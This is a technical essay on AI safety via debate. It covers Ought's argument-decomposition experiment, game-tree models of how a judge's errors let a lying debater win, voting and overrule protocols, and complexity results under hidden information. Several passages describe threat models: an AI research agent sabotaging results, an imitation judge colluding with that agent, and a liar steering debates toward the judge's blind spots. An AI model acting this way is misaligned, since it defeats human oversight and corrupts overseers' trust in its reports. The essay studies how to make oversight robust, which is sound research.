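In 2020 the research organisation Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment on whether people can judge an argument together if each sees only a small piece. An expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to think the claim was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and quotations, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

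Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true given its support. At least four people judged each step. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

Ought tested each argument in three forms. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, they also saw subclaims between the main claim and the quotations, so each argument had about four steps.

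| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

With no evidence, people were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Quotations helped, but it is unclear whether further decomposition did. Ought says its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly, and some depth-2 judges could see up to 600 characters of text instead of 400.

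The percentages in the table are also flattering, because Ought set the pass marks after seeing the data. It chose a separate mark for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2, a step passed if roughly its most sceptical judge gave it more than 23%. When Ought used the median judge and a pass mark of 75% instead, only 55% of verdicts were correct, no better than at depth 0.

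The result depended heavily on the pass mark because judges disagreed widely about the same few lines. Some true claims got high estimates from everyone, but no false claim got low estimates from everyone. Most average estimates were above 50%, even for claims the experts had written to be false.

These steps were quick to read, but the judge couldn't settle some of them from what she had been shown. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the characters were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were spread through the review and wouldn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

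Missing evidence caused even more trouble. In another argument, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could rebut only by quoting the review, and there was no way to quote an absence of evidence. At one pass mark, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. Ought suggested letting experts make their own claims in rebuttals, but had not tried it.

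In the same setting, judges also rejected 12 true claims, six of them at least partly because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer can praise a film through two paragraphs of description without any one sentence saying that it is good. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases.

The experiment tested only the pieces of a debate, since Bob couldn't choose which step to attack and nobody could answer a rebuttal. The claims also came from Ought's staff, who were told to choose ones that suited a depth-2 argument. That should have made the task easier, which makes the disagreement among judges more worrying.

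### Inferences about things the judge has never heard of

A judge can sometimes check a step without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics that is new to the judge. Alice says that the first mistake is on page 1729. After several rounds, the dispute comes down to four lines of category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

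1. Forgetful functors are unique.
2. So are left adjoints.
3. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
4. Therefore this free functor is unique.

Alice accepts lines 1 to 3 and rejects line 4. The judge may not know what a functor is, but she can see that line 4 follows from the earlier lines, just as she could if they were about the oldest tree in the only park. Alice can't then reject line 2 instead, because she has already said that the first mistake is in line 4.

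The check is easy, but not quite as safe as it looks. Mathematicians usually call left adjoints unique "up to isomorphism", meaning that any two have the same structure, though there may be more than one. The inference is fine if "unique" has that sense in every line, but a judge who doesn't know that the word has two senses can't tell whether someone has switched between them. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

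They also consider a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still decide everything in PSPACE, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. They suspect that people limited to three statements at a time would do worse.

Many expert concepts can't be handled by form alone. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more conclusions than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an explicit argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts keep her own reasoning short, and the argument gets much longer when she has to do without them.

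Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees of honest arguments for correct answers in the team's physics debates. Each tree had around 30 claims and was less than half filled in. On a problem called "Three bergs", the honest argument had more than 20 claims and had reached the end of only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim, because the argument still had to be restructured to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air as well as in water.

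The ends of these trees were also hard to judge. The largest disagreement at any end was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. If a conclusion needs 60 steps, each 99% likely to be right independently of the others, it is only about 55% likely to follow. At 96% per step, it is about 9% likely. A long honest argument therefore needs the judge to be nearly certain at every end, but people are seldom that certain about anything they have just learned.

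### Ten papers that share an assumption

Everything so far assumes that if a conclusion is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, describe a hypothetical case where this fails in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is secretly pursuing its own goals. They write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the new agents are safe. The papers would make a strong case if they were independent, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how such agents behave.

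Suppose each of ten papers has a 30% chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about six in a million. If the papers share a theory that has a 30% chance of being false, and they all mislead exactly when it is false, that probability is 30%. In both cases, a judge who examines any one paper finds a result that is 70% reliable, and the paper may report that accurately. Bob can't point to a wrong step in any of the papers, because the mistake is in how someone combined them.

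Comparing the papers in pairs may not help because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated. For example, two people each toss a coin, and a third writes "heads" if the tosses match and "tails" if they don't. Any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater should summarise all the evidence and the other should challenge any part of the summary. They said this works perfectly when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, as the prime counts do, but were unsure about other cases. The method would help somewhat here, because Bob could say that all ten papers rely on one theory, and the judge could easily confirm this by looking at each paper. But she would then have to decide how much to lower her confidence, and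 she has no easy way to check that either. Bob also can't name shared assumptions he hasn't noticed, and if he and the agents that wrote the papers are copies of one model, they may well miss the same ones.

Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on which, as a possible aid to combining the evidence. Relying on a few key papers would also make this simpler, but then people have to trust whoever picked the papers. Some of the smaller questions would need judgment too, such as how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of another. Decomposition is still worthwhile if each of these questions is easier than the original one, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that is true in safety research.

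### Quotations, calculations and code

Informal checks can be easy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Hardly anyone could write down the rule they use, but people agree on the answer. So a debate in ordinary language could end in a claim that people can check without a formula or a machine.

An argument can also end well at a claim that software can test. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in a document, which is why several debate experiments let the judge see verified quotations. It can also repeat a calculation, or run a program and check whether its tests pass. Checking some calculations takes much less computation than repeating them. For example, to test a claimed product of two large matrices (grids of numbers), software can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results.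 A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most once in 32.

These checks often settle less than the debaters were arguing about. Checking the film review confirmed only that it contained the words "slumming brats". A program can pass every test and still not do what its user wanted. At the bus meeting, software could confirm that another city reported a 12% rise in ridership and calculate what the same rise would mean here, but it couldn't confirm that the two cities are similar enough to compare.

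The prime-counting game avoids this problem because each link is a simple addition, as easy to check as the ending. Some practical disputes come close to this. If the total in a set of accounts is wrong, either someone added wrongly or an entry is wrong, and an opponent who knows which can lead the auditor to a single receipt. Disputes about a timetable, a program that gives the wrong output on a known input, or a proof written out in Lean can be narrowed down in the same way.

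## How much damage do a judge's mistakes do?

Even when a debate narrows a dispute to a single receipt, the judge can misread the receipt. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such mistakes, since its judges are "limited but free of error". They still expect that, above some level of judging ability, the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit on debate.

Theorem 1 doesn't establish that such a level exists. Whether it exists, and how high it is, depends as much on the shape of the argument as on the judge. Small game trees are enough to show this.

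### One wrong verdict among 256 endings

Suppose Alice defends a false claim and Bob is honest. In every round Alice chooses between two moves, and Bob has one good reply to each. After eight rounds the debate can end in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Bob should win in all of them, but the judge has a 1% chance of being wrong at each ending.

The calculation depends on some assumptions. The judge's errors are fixed, so the same ending always gets the same verdict. They are also independent, so a wrong verdict at one ending doesn't make a wrong verdict at another more likely. Both debaters know where the errors are and play optimally. Finally, Bob loses if he gives any reply other than the good one.

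Alice then wins if the judge is wrong at even one of the 256 endings, because she can steer the debate to that ending and Bob cannot stop her. The probability that the judge is right at all 256 is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so Alice has a 92% chance of winning.

| Rounds | Possible endings | Liar's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 14.9% |
| 6 | 64 | 47.4% |
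| 8 | 256 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.997% |

Every extra round makes the result less reliable here, even though a longer debate is supposed to let the same judge settle harder questions. Any error rate above zero is too high once a debate is long enough. Keeping Alice's chance down to 5% over eight rounds requires a judge who is wrong at no more than about one ending in 5,000, and each further round halves the permitted error rate.

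Most of the damage comes from Alice knowing where the judge's errors are. If she didn't know, she would reach an error 1% of the time, whether the debate lasted one round or a hundred. A more capable liar is better at predicting the judge, so she gains more from the same mistakes.

A referee's mistakes do just as much damage in the prime-counting game. There are about 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, so a referee who misjudges one number in 10²⁰ gets about 10¹⁰ of them wrong. The total that wins under optimal play is then almost certainly false. An exact count is an extreme case of sensitivity, which is how easily errors in a few subclaims overturn a conclusion.

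### When the honest side has a second good reply

Bob does far better if he has two good replies in every round. Let ε be the chance that the judge is wrong at any one ending. In a one-round debate, a move by Alice works only if the judge is wrong after both of Bob's replies, which has probability ε². Alice has two moves to choose from, so her chance of winning is

f(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε²)².

With ε = 0.01, Alice's chance is about 0.02%. A two-round debate replaces each ending with a complete one-round debate, so her chance falls to f(0.0002), or about 8 in 100 million.

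Her chance keeps shrinking with each round as long as f(ε) is smaller than ε. The threshold is the point where the two are equal:

1 − ε = (1 − ε²)² = (1 − ε)²(1 + ε)².

Dividing both sides by 1 − ε gives 1 = (1 − ε)(1 + ε)². Multiplying this out and dividing by ε gives ε² + ε = 1, so ε = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62.

If the judge is wrong at fewer than 62% of endings, Bob almost certainly wins a long enough debate. This isn't entirely good news, because it also covers a judge who tosses a coin at every ending, and her verdicts contain no information about the claim. Bob wins because he moves last and chooses the ending, and he would win just as surely if Alice's claim were true.

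Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob is the liar, in a tree of the same shape. Alice wins at each ending with probability 1 − ε, and by the same equation she wins long debates only if that probability is above 0.618. The judge must therefore be wrong at fewer than 38.2% of endings. Nobody knows in advance which debater is lying, so the judge has to meet this stricter limit.

The 38% limit falls quickly as the liar's options increase. If a lying Alice can choose among ten moves in each round and Bob has two good replies, he can tolerate an error rate of about 10.5%. With 100 moves, that drops to about 1%. In English, she can choose from far more than 100 sentences, so Bob needs either a very accurate judge or many good replies that don't all fail together.

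In the MNIST debates with precommitment, the honest debater usually won, even though the liar was free to look for the judge's mistakes. This was probably because an image offers dozens of pixels to reveal, so when some would have misled the judge, the honest debater could reveal others that still worked.

### Programs that look further ahead and play worse

Game-playing programs face a version of this problem. In a method called minimax, a chess program looks several moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a rough score, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Optimal play in a debate amounts to the same calculation, with the judge's verdicts in place of the scores.

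Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, showed that there are infinitely many game trees for which looking further ahead makes a program's choices "more and more random". Nau called this behaviour pathological. Almost everyone in the field had long believed that looking further ahead led to better moves.

These first examples relied on a theoretical model of the errors in the scores. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found the same effect in a playable game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid, and each square contains a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it contains a 1, whoever moved last wins.

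Like the prime-counting game, Pearl's game halves what is left at every move. Counting the 1s in a position is a natural way to score it, and this score becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. Looking further ahead tended to improve the program's decisions when seven or fewer moves were left. But in longer games, it increasingly often made them worse unless the program could see almost to the end. A debate may therefore get less reliable as it gets longer, even if its later claims are easier to judge than its earlier ones.

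Nau's analysis uses the Last Player Theorem, which gives the 38.2% threshold. If each player has two moves to choose from each turn and more than 38.2% of the squares favour the last player, that player almost certainly has a winning strategy in a long game. The threshold falls to 16.5% with ten moves to choose from and 5.6% with fifty. For an honest debater who doesn't have the last move, these percentages are the highest judge error rates at which she can still win, even if all her moves are good.

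Yet looking further ahead helped in chess, where it was a main reason for the success of the program Deep Blue. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a later explanation by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology is worst when players have many moves, when neighbouring positions have very different values, and when the scores take only a few distinct values. It appeared in parts of chess and in variants of the African game Kalah, but was not widespread in real games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, also reports that minimax tends to magnify errors in the scores but that pathology is infrequent in practice.

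Debate in natural language has two of these warning signs, since debaters have a huge number of moves and the verdict has only two values. The effect of similar positions is harder to predict. If the judge reacts the same way to every version of an argument, a liar gains little by trying a thousand versions, but Bob's good replies may also fail together. Suppose Alice has two moves, Bob has two replies to each, and the judge has a 1% error rate. If the judge is wrong after one of Bob's replies, she has a 50% chance of being wrong after the other. Alice's chance of winning a one-round debate is then about 1%, instead of the 0.02% it would be if the errors were independent, so Bob's second reply only cancels out Alice's second move.

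The scoring is easier for designers to change. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains how each level of minimax can bring graded scores closer to their true values. For a related reason, Irving and colleagues suggest having the judge award a score between −1 and 1. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight that slightly raises the chance of winning but lowers the expected score. A losing debater may similarly gamble on a misleading claim. If the size of the win counts, such gambles lose more on average than they gain, but the judge then has to decide both which side was better and by how much.

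### Errors that a second look would catch

The trees assume that the judge repeats her mistakes, but many mistakes are random. A tired judge who misreads 10:15 as 11:15 will probably read it correctly the next time, so Alice can't predict the mistake and steer towards it. If all the judge's errors are random, with a 1% chance at every ending, Alice's chance stays at 1% however long the debate is.

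Designers can reduce it further by holding a vote, which is the first item on Irving and colleagues' list of remedies for weak judges. Suppose each of five judges is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if three, four or five of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. With thirteen judges it is about 0.01%. This is affordable because a debate has only one actual ending, so the judges don't have to vote on the other 255.

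It also helps to choose the judges after the debate. Suppose debaters have learned the individual quirks of a permanent panel of five. The panel would always be wrong about the same 0.9% or so of endings. Alice could reach one of them 89% of the time in the eight-round tree where Bob has one good reply. If the panel is new each time, she can't know in advance which endings it will get wrong.

Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal studied random errors inside longer computations in their 1994 paper "Computing with Noisy Information". They consider programs that have a fixed chance of misreading a value each time they look at it, whatever happened on earlier attempts. To guard against these errors, a program that needs N values can read each one a number of times proportional to log N and go with the majority. Some tasks need all this repetition, such as working out whether N bits contain an odd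 number of 1s. Others need much less, such as finding an item's place in a sorted list of length N, which still takes a number of comparisons proportional to log N, as it would without errors.

A judge could use the same method to settle the million-gate circuit by reading 23 bits. If she misreads 1% of bits, she has about a 21% chance of getting at least one of the 23 wrong. Reading each bit three times and going with the majority lowers this to about 0.7%.

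### Errors that people share

Adding more votes doesn't reduce the error rate when everyone makes the same mistakes. If everyone is wrong about the same tenth of endings, the error rate stays at 10% whether five people vote or five thousand. Voting can even increase the error rate. If 60% of people hold the mistaken view on a question, a majority vote of five randomly chosen people is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

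Irving and colleagues worry about a systematic error of this kind. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's answer may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Besides voting, Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who do well on tests of judging ability, asking judges what is known rather than what they believe, and identifying questions that people can't judge with confidence.

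Systematic errors also tend to occur together, so a second good reply may not protect against them. If both sides have two moves in every round, an eight-round debate has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible endings. To be sure of winning, Alice needs one move in each round that works against both of Bob's replies. Those moves lead to only 2⁸ = 256 endings. If the judge is wrong at exactly those endings, Bob still loses, even though the judge is right at more than 99.6% of all endings.

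Independent errors would almost never form that pattern, but a bias easily could. Suppose the judge at the bus meeting believes any claim that includes a precise percentage. Alice answers each objection with another percentage, so whatever Bob says, the debate reaches an ending that the judge gets wrong.

The difference between random and systematic error matters a great deal in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest, and a model that imitates human judges decides the debates.

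One of the sketch's main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that the verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. The assumption therefore requires little systematic error both in people's judgments about the world and in how the model represents those people.

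Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates as evidence about the people who judge. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. Where there are no known answers, researchers could check that verdicts look reasonable and avoid familiar biases, but they might miss unfamiliar ones. They would also need to know how much systematic error is acceptable. The game trees suggest that no single percentage can set that limit, because errors at 0.4% of endings can ruin the result and errors at 30% can be harmless, depending on where they fall.

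The main danger with the imitation judge is that it deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues hope tests could show that the judge isn't capable of this, since it doesn't need to be superhuman.

They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, so they limit how much depends on it. The agent handles only technical questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, which would rule out the question about free buses. It is also meant to work in a setting where a few wrong answers can't do serious harm.

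### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Researchers at the institute have since worked out a protocol along these lines. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose in advance up to a share ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size.

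A full list of the questions on which Bob wants to overrule the judge would be far too long to write out, so the protocol uses an idea from cross-examination. A saved copy of Bob, restarted for each question, says whether he wants to overrule the judge on it. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it overrules too many. However, Bob must have worked out most of his objections before the copy is made.

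In the 256-ending tree, this fully protects an honest Bob, who can correct every mistake if the judge is wrong at no more than 1% of the endings. But if Alice is honest and has only one good move in each round, a lying Bob with two replies can overrule a single correct verdict and steer the debate to that ending. Even two good moves per round don't protect her in a seven-round debate, where Bob can guarantee a win by overruling the verdicts at 128 well-chosen endings out of 16,384, which is less than 1%.

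The protocol therefore makes false claims harder to establish, but it also rejects many true ones. This problem could be especially severe on specialised subjects, where the questions that bear on one difficult claim may be such a tiny share of all questions that Bob can overrule the judge on every one of them.

The share of questions people get wrong also depends on which questions they are asked. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters who have learned to exploit a judge won't keep to ordinary questions. To estimate how often people are wrong about the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, designers could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of them. Designers could also raise ε, the margin for error, until debates stop producing useful results, and then lower it a little. This would find the largest margin that leaves the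 system useful, but it wouldn't show whether that margin is large enough for safety.

### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

Optimal play assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond. In training, they have to learn this from her verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some of those verdicts are wrong. In each round of the paper's model, the debaters see a question, propose an answer and exchange arguments, and then the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know that the judge belongs to a set of possible judges, each corresponding to a different way of answering the questions. Proposing a wrong answer counts as a mistake, but the only feedback the debaters get is the verdict.

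Let d be the number of mistakes that the best non-random strategy makes in the worst case when every verdict is correct. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there is a set of judges for which k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also describe a randomized strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any set of judges with a finite d.

In ordinary online learning, the learner guesses an answer and a teacher then gives its own. If k of the teacher's answers are wrong, a good learner makes at most k + O(√(kL) + L) mistakes, where L measures the difficulty of the problem, much as d does. For large k this total is close to k, so the learner's error rate ends up close to the teacher's. In debate, the learner's error rate may never get that close to the judge's.

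The proof uses an example with one yes-or-no question and 4d possible arguments. If the answer is "no", the judge always says "no". If it is "yes", she says "yes" only when she hears one particular argument. The two debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 2d rounds to try them all. If they propose "yes" in half of those rounds and "no" in the other half, they make d mistakes and then know the answer.

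If the judge wrongly says "no" the first k times she hears the winning argument, the debaters can't rule out any argument until they have tried it more than k times. Until she says "yes", they can do little better than guess. Lechner and colleagues show that the debaters make about kd mistakes over 4kd rounds. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the debaters are wrong in about 10,000 of 40,000 rounds (25%), while the judge is wrong in at most 1,000 (2.5%).

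This is a worst case, because an adversary chooses exactly which verdicts to get wrong. But the result is optimistic in assuming that the debaters work together to find the right answer. Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while debaters who each pursue their own score can be wrong in half of all rounds, even though every verdict is correct.

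Wrong verdicts can do damage even without an adversary. In a third example, the two debaters choose their arguments at random, and a judge who makes no errors favours the right answer three quarters of the time. The debaters follow the majority of her past verdicts and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. Lechner and colleagues then replace a random third of the verdicts with verdicts for the wrong answer. The right answer now wins 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time, so the debaters can learn nothing from the verdicts, and no strategy does better than guessing.

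These errors may not cancel out in training the way random errors are expected to. They occur in random rounds, but the wrong verdicts all favour the same wrong answer. Researchers who measure only how often a judge is wrong would miss this bias.

### The price of an extra check

Designers might respond by asking the judge to check more. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang and colleagues calculate the effect of adding checks when a human judge can make mistakes. One AI system defends a claim, and the judge accepts it only if it passes every check. Each extra check gives the judge another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one, because the AI may answer badly or the judge may make a mistake.

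Suppose the judge does each check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim passes a correctly done check with probability at most q. If every mistake gives the wrong result, a false claim passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). A true claim passes with probability at least c, provided the AI always answers adequately. Multiplying each of these bounds over all the checks gives bounds for the whole review.

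In one of their examples, q is 20%, and c starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check.

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% |
| 11 | 0.000005% | 80.1% |
| 12 | 0.000001% | 78.0% |

Suppose we want to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 is guaranteed to achieve this. A single check accepts too many false claims, and with 12, the calculation no longer guarantees that enough true claims are accepted.

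The safety case sketch has the same trade-off. In it, the company accepts a research paper from the agent only if the paper is judged true in each of several debates. Repeating the debate makes a false paper less likely to get through by luck, but it also gives a good paper more chances to be rejected, and it doesn't help with a mistake that every judge would make.

Splitting one large check into several small ones helps only if the small ones are much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a claimed product of two matrices, multiplying the matrices out or running five quick random tests that compare both sides of the equation. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones. In their model, with the same total effort, full multiplication accepts up to 6.2% of wrong products. The five tests accept up to 3.3% of wrong products and at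 least 91.1% of correct ones, so only the tests meet both targets. But this result depends on how mentally demanding they assume each method is. If full multiplication is half as demanding as they assume, it also meets both targets and accepts at least 96.6% of correct products.

A judge's mistakes do more damage when the list of requirements is long. Suppose the conference organiser does each of her 190 random checks correctly 99% of the time, and every mistake counts against the schedule. A schedule with no conflicts then passes all the checks only about 15% of the time.

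When an opponent names one requirement, the organiser makes one check instead of 190, and so has only one chance to reject a perfect schedule by mistake. But an opponent who says that a perfect schedule breaks a requirement is wrong or lying, and a liar will choose the requirement that the organiser is most likely to misread.

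## What changes when the players cannot see everything?

Alice wins the game ∃x∀y∃z F by setting x true and then copying Bob's y into z. Suppose that, after setting x, she writes her value for z and Bob writes his for y on slips of paper, which they hand to the referee without seeing each other's.

As before, Alice should set x true, and F then holds exactly when the slips match.

| | Bob writes "true" | Bob writes "false" |
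|---|---|---|
| Alice writes "true" | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Alice writes "false" | Bob wins | Alice wins |

Neither player can be sure of winning, since each value loses to one of the opponent's values. But if Alice tosses a fair coin to choose z, she wins half the time whatever Bob does, and Bob can guarantee himself half the wins in the same way. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. A player who favours one value, even slightly, will lose more than half the time to an opponent who knows it.

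When the slips are hidden, Alice's chance of winning is therefore halfway between her chances in the two public games on F, one of which she is sure to win and the other sure to lose.

This breaks the last step of Theorem 1, where the winner's identity gives the answer. A referee can still learn something from how often Alice wins, and Feigenbaum (1998) describes two ways to do this in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. In the exact version, the answer is "yes" if Alice can win at least half the time and "no" otherwise. The approximate version requires that she can win at least two thirds of the time when the answer is "yes" and at most one third when it is "no". The game with slips counts as a "yes" in the exact version, but the approximate version excludes it.

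The approximate version is far more practical because the majority result of about a hundred plays is nearly always right, whereas telling a 50% chance from a 49.9999% chance would take around a trillion plays.

Designers may create this kind of game on purpose. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters make their statements simultaneously, so that neither gains from going first or second. The drawback is that a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, replaces optimal play, and the game may be noisier or harder to learn.

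### How secrecy can help a referee

Suppose three events overlap, so no two of them can share a room, and Alice claims that two rooms are enough. The referee picks two of her assistants and asks each which room one event is in. He may ask both about the same event or about different ones. They pass if they name the same room for the same event and different rooms for different events.

If the second assistant hears the first one's question, the two of them always pass. The first says "room 1" whichever event the question is about, and the second says "room 1" if her question is about the same event and "room 2" if it isn't.

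If neither assistant hears the other's question, they can only answer from lists drawn up in advance. The lists have to agree, and with three events and only two rooms, every list puts two events in the same room. Even the best pair of lists fails on two of the nine possible pairs of questions. A referee who picks questions at random therefore has at least a 22% chance of catching the assistants in one round, and at least a 92% chance over ten rounds.

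In an ordinary quantifier game, a player's choice may depend on every earlier move. Here each assistant's answer may depend on only one of the referee's two questions. Peterson, Reif and Azhar studied formulas that set such limits by listing, for each "there exists" variable, the "for all" variables it may depend on. In *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001), they proved that deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXP-complete, whereas deciding who wins an ordinary quantifier game is PSPACE-complete.

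Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, explain the result as a game in which one player faces a team of two, each of whom sees only part of that player's move. A team member's strategy is a table with one row for every question she might face, so it has 2ⁿ rows if questions are n bits long. Given both tables, a computer can check every combination of questions in exponential time, so the tables serve as the exponentially long proof that NEXP allows. The game is this hard even though each player moves only once, whereas an ordinary quantifier game needs many changes of turn to reach PSPACE. Cross-examination works the same way, with copies of Alice as the team.

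Secrecy also matters when only two players compete and each talks to the referee in private. The table below also uses EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP.

| What the two players know | What a polynomial-time referee can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see every move | PSPACE |
| Each talks privately with the referee for one round | PSPACE |
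| Each talks privately for polynomially many rounds and remembers everything | EXP |
| The player arguing for "yes" forgets earlier rounds, but the opponent doesn't | NEXP |

Feige and Kilian proved the second and third results in 1997, for the approximate version. The second result is that one private round can decide every problem that a public debate with polynomially many rounds can. Little was known about the cases in between. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) lists the power of games with any fixed number of turns, three or more, as an open question.

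Hidden information also makes games harder to play well. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, studied games that limit the memory needed to describe a position but not the number of moves. Working out who wins takes time exponential in that memory if every position is public, and can take doubly exponential time if parts of the position are private. For scale, 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. A referee can use hidden information to settle harder questions only if the players can find the best moves in these harder games.

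An honest player does just as well with information hidden from her if she could have written down all her answers in advance. With three rooms, Alice's assistants could follow one correct list and pass every time. But in the game on F, the right value of z depends on y, so hiding y deprives Alice of a win she should have had. For a debate in English, this suggests hiding the later argument from a debater who is stating what she means or believes, and showing everything to a debater who is writing a rebuttal.

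### Evidence, beliefs and a coin

In most real disputes, nobody has designed what information is hidden from whom. Much of the hidden information may be hidden only from the judge, and debate can handle that. Irving and colleagues imagine asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. The judge can't take in the whole picture, but the debaters can show her small patches. If Alice picks a misleading patch, Bob can show another. This works because both debaters have the whole picture and neither can fake a patch.

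Debate stops being a reliable way to test a claim when only one side has the evidence. Suppose a bus company's representative tells the council that a confidential contract would double the cost of extra buses. A resident who opposes her can't check the contract for a clause that contradicts her. The council could ignore evidence that the other side hasn't seen, but it might then ignore a genuine contract that should decide the question.

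The representative might want to prove her point without showing the contract. Cryptographers can do this for many mathematical claims with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a solution exists and reveal nothing else about it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result about hiding such evidence to debates that rely on black-box judgments. If the honest opponent is efficient, a protocol with a single prover can replace the debate and keep the same guarantees, so the limits on single provers also apply to debate. The evidence would also have to stay hidden even if the opponent and the judge cooperated.

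A debater's beliefs can also be hidden. In the game on F, setting x true has the same effect whether Alice has a plan or is guessing, but in an argument the judge may want to know whether Alice believes what she says. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's earlier activations, the internal calculations of a neural network. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bob might see that Alice doesn't believe her claim about the contract and still be unable to show the judge why it is false.

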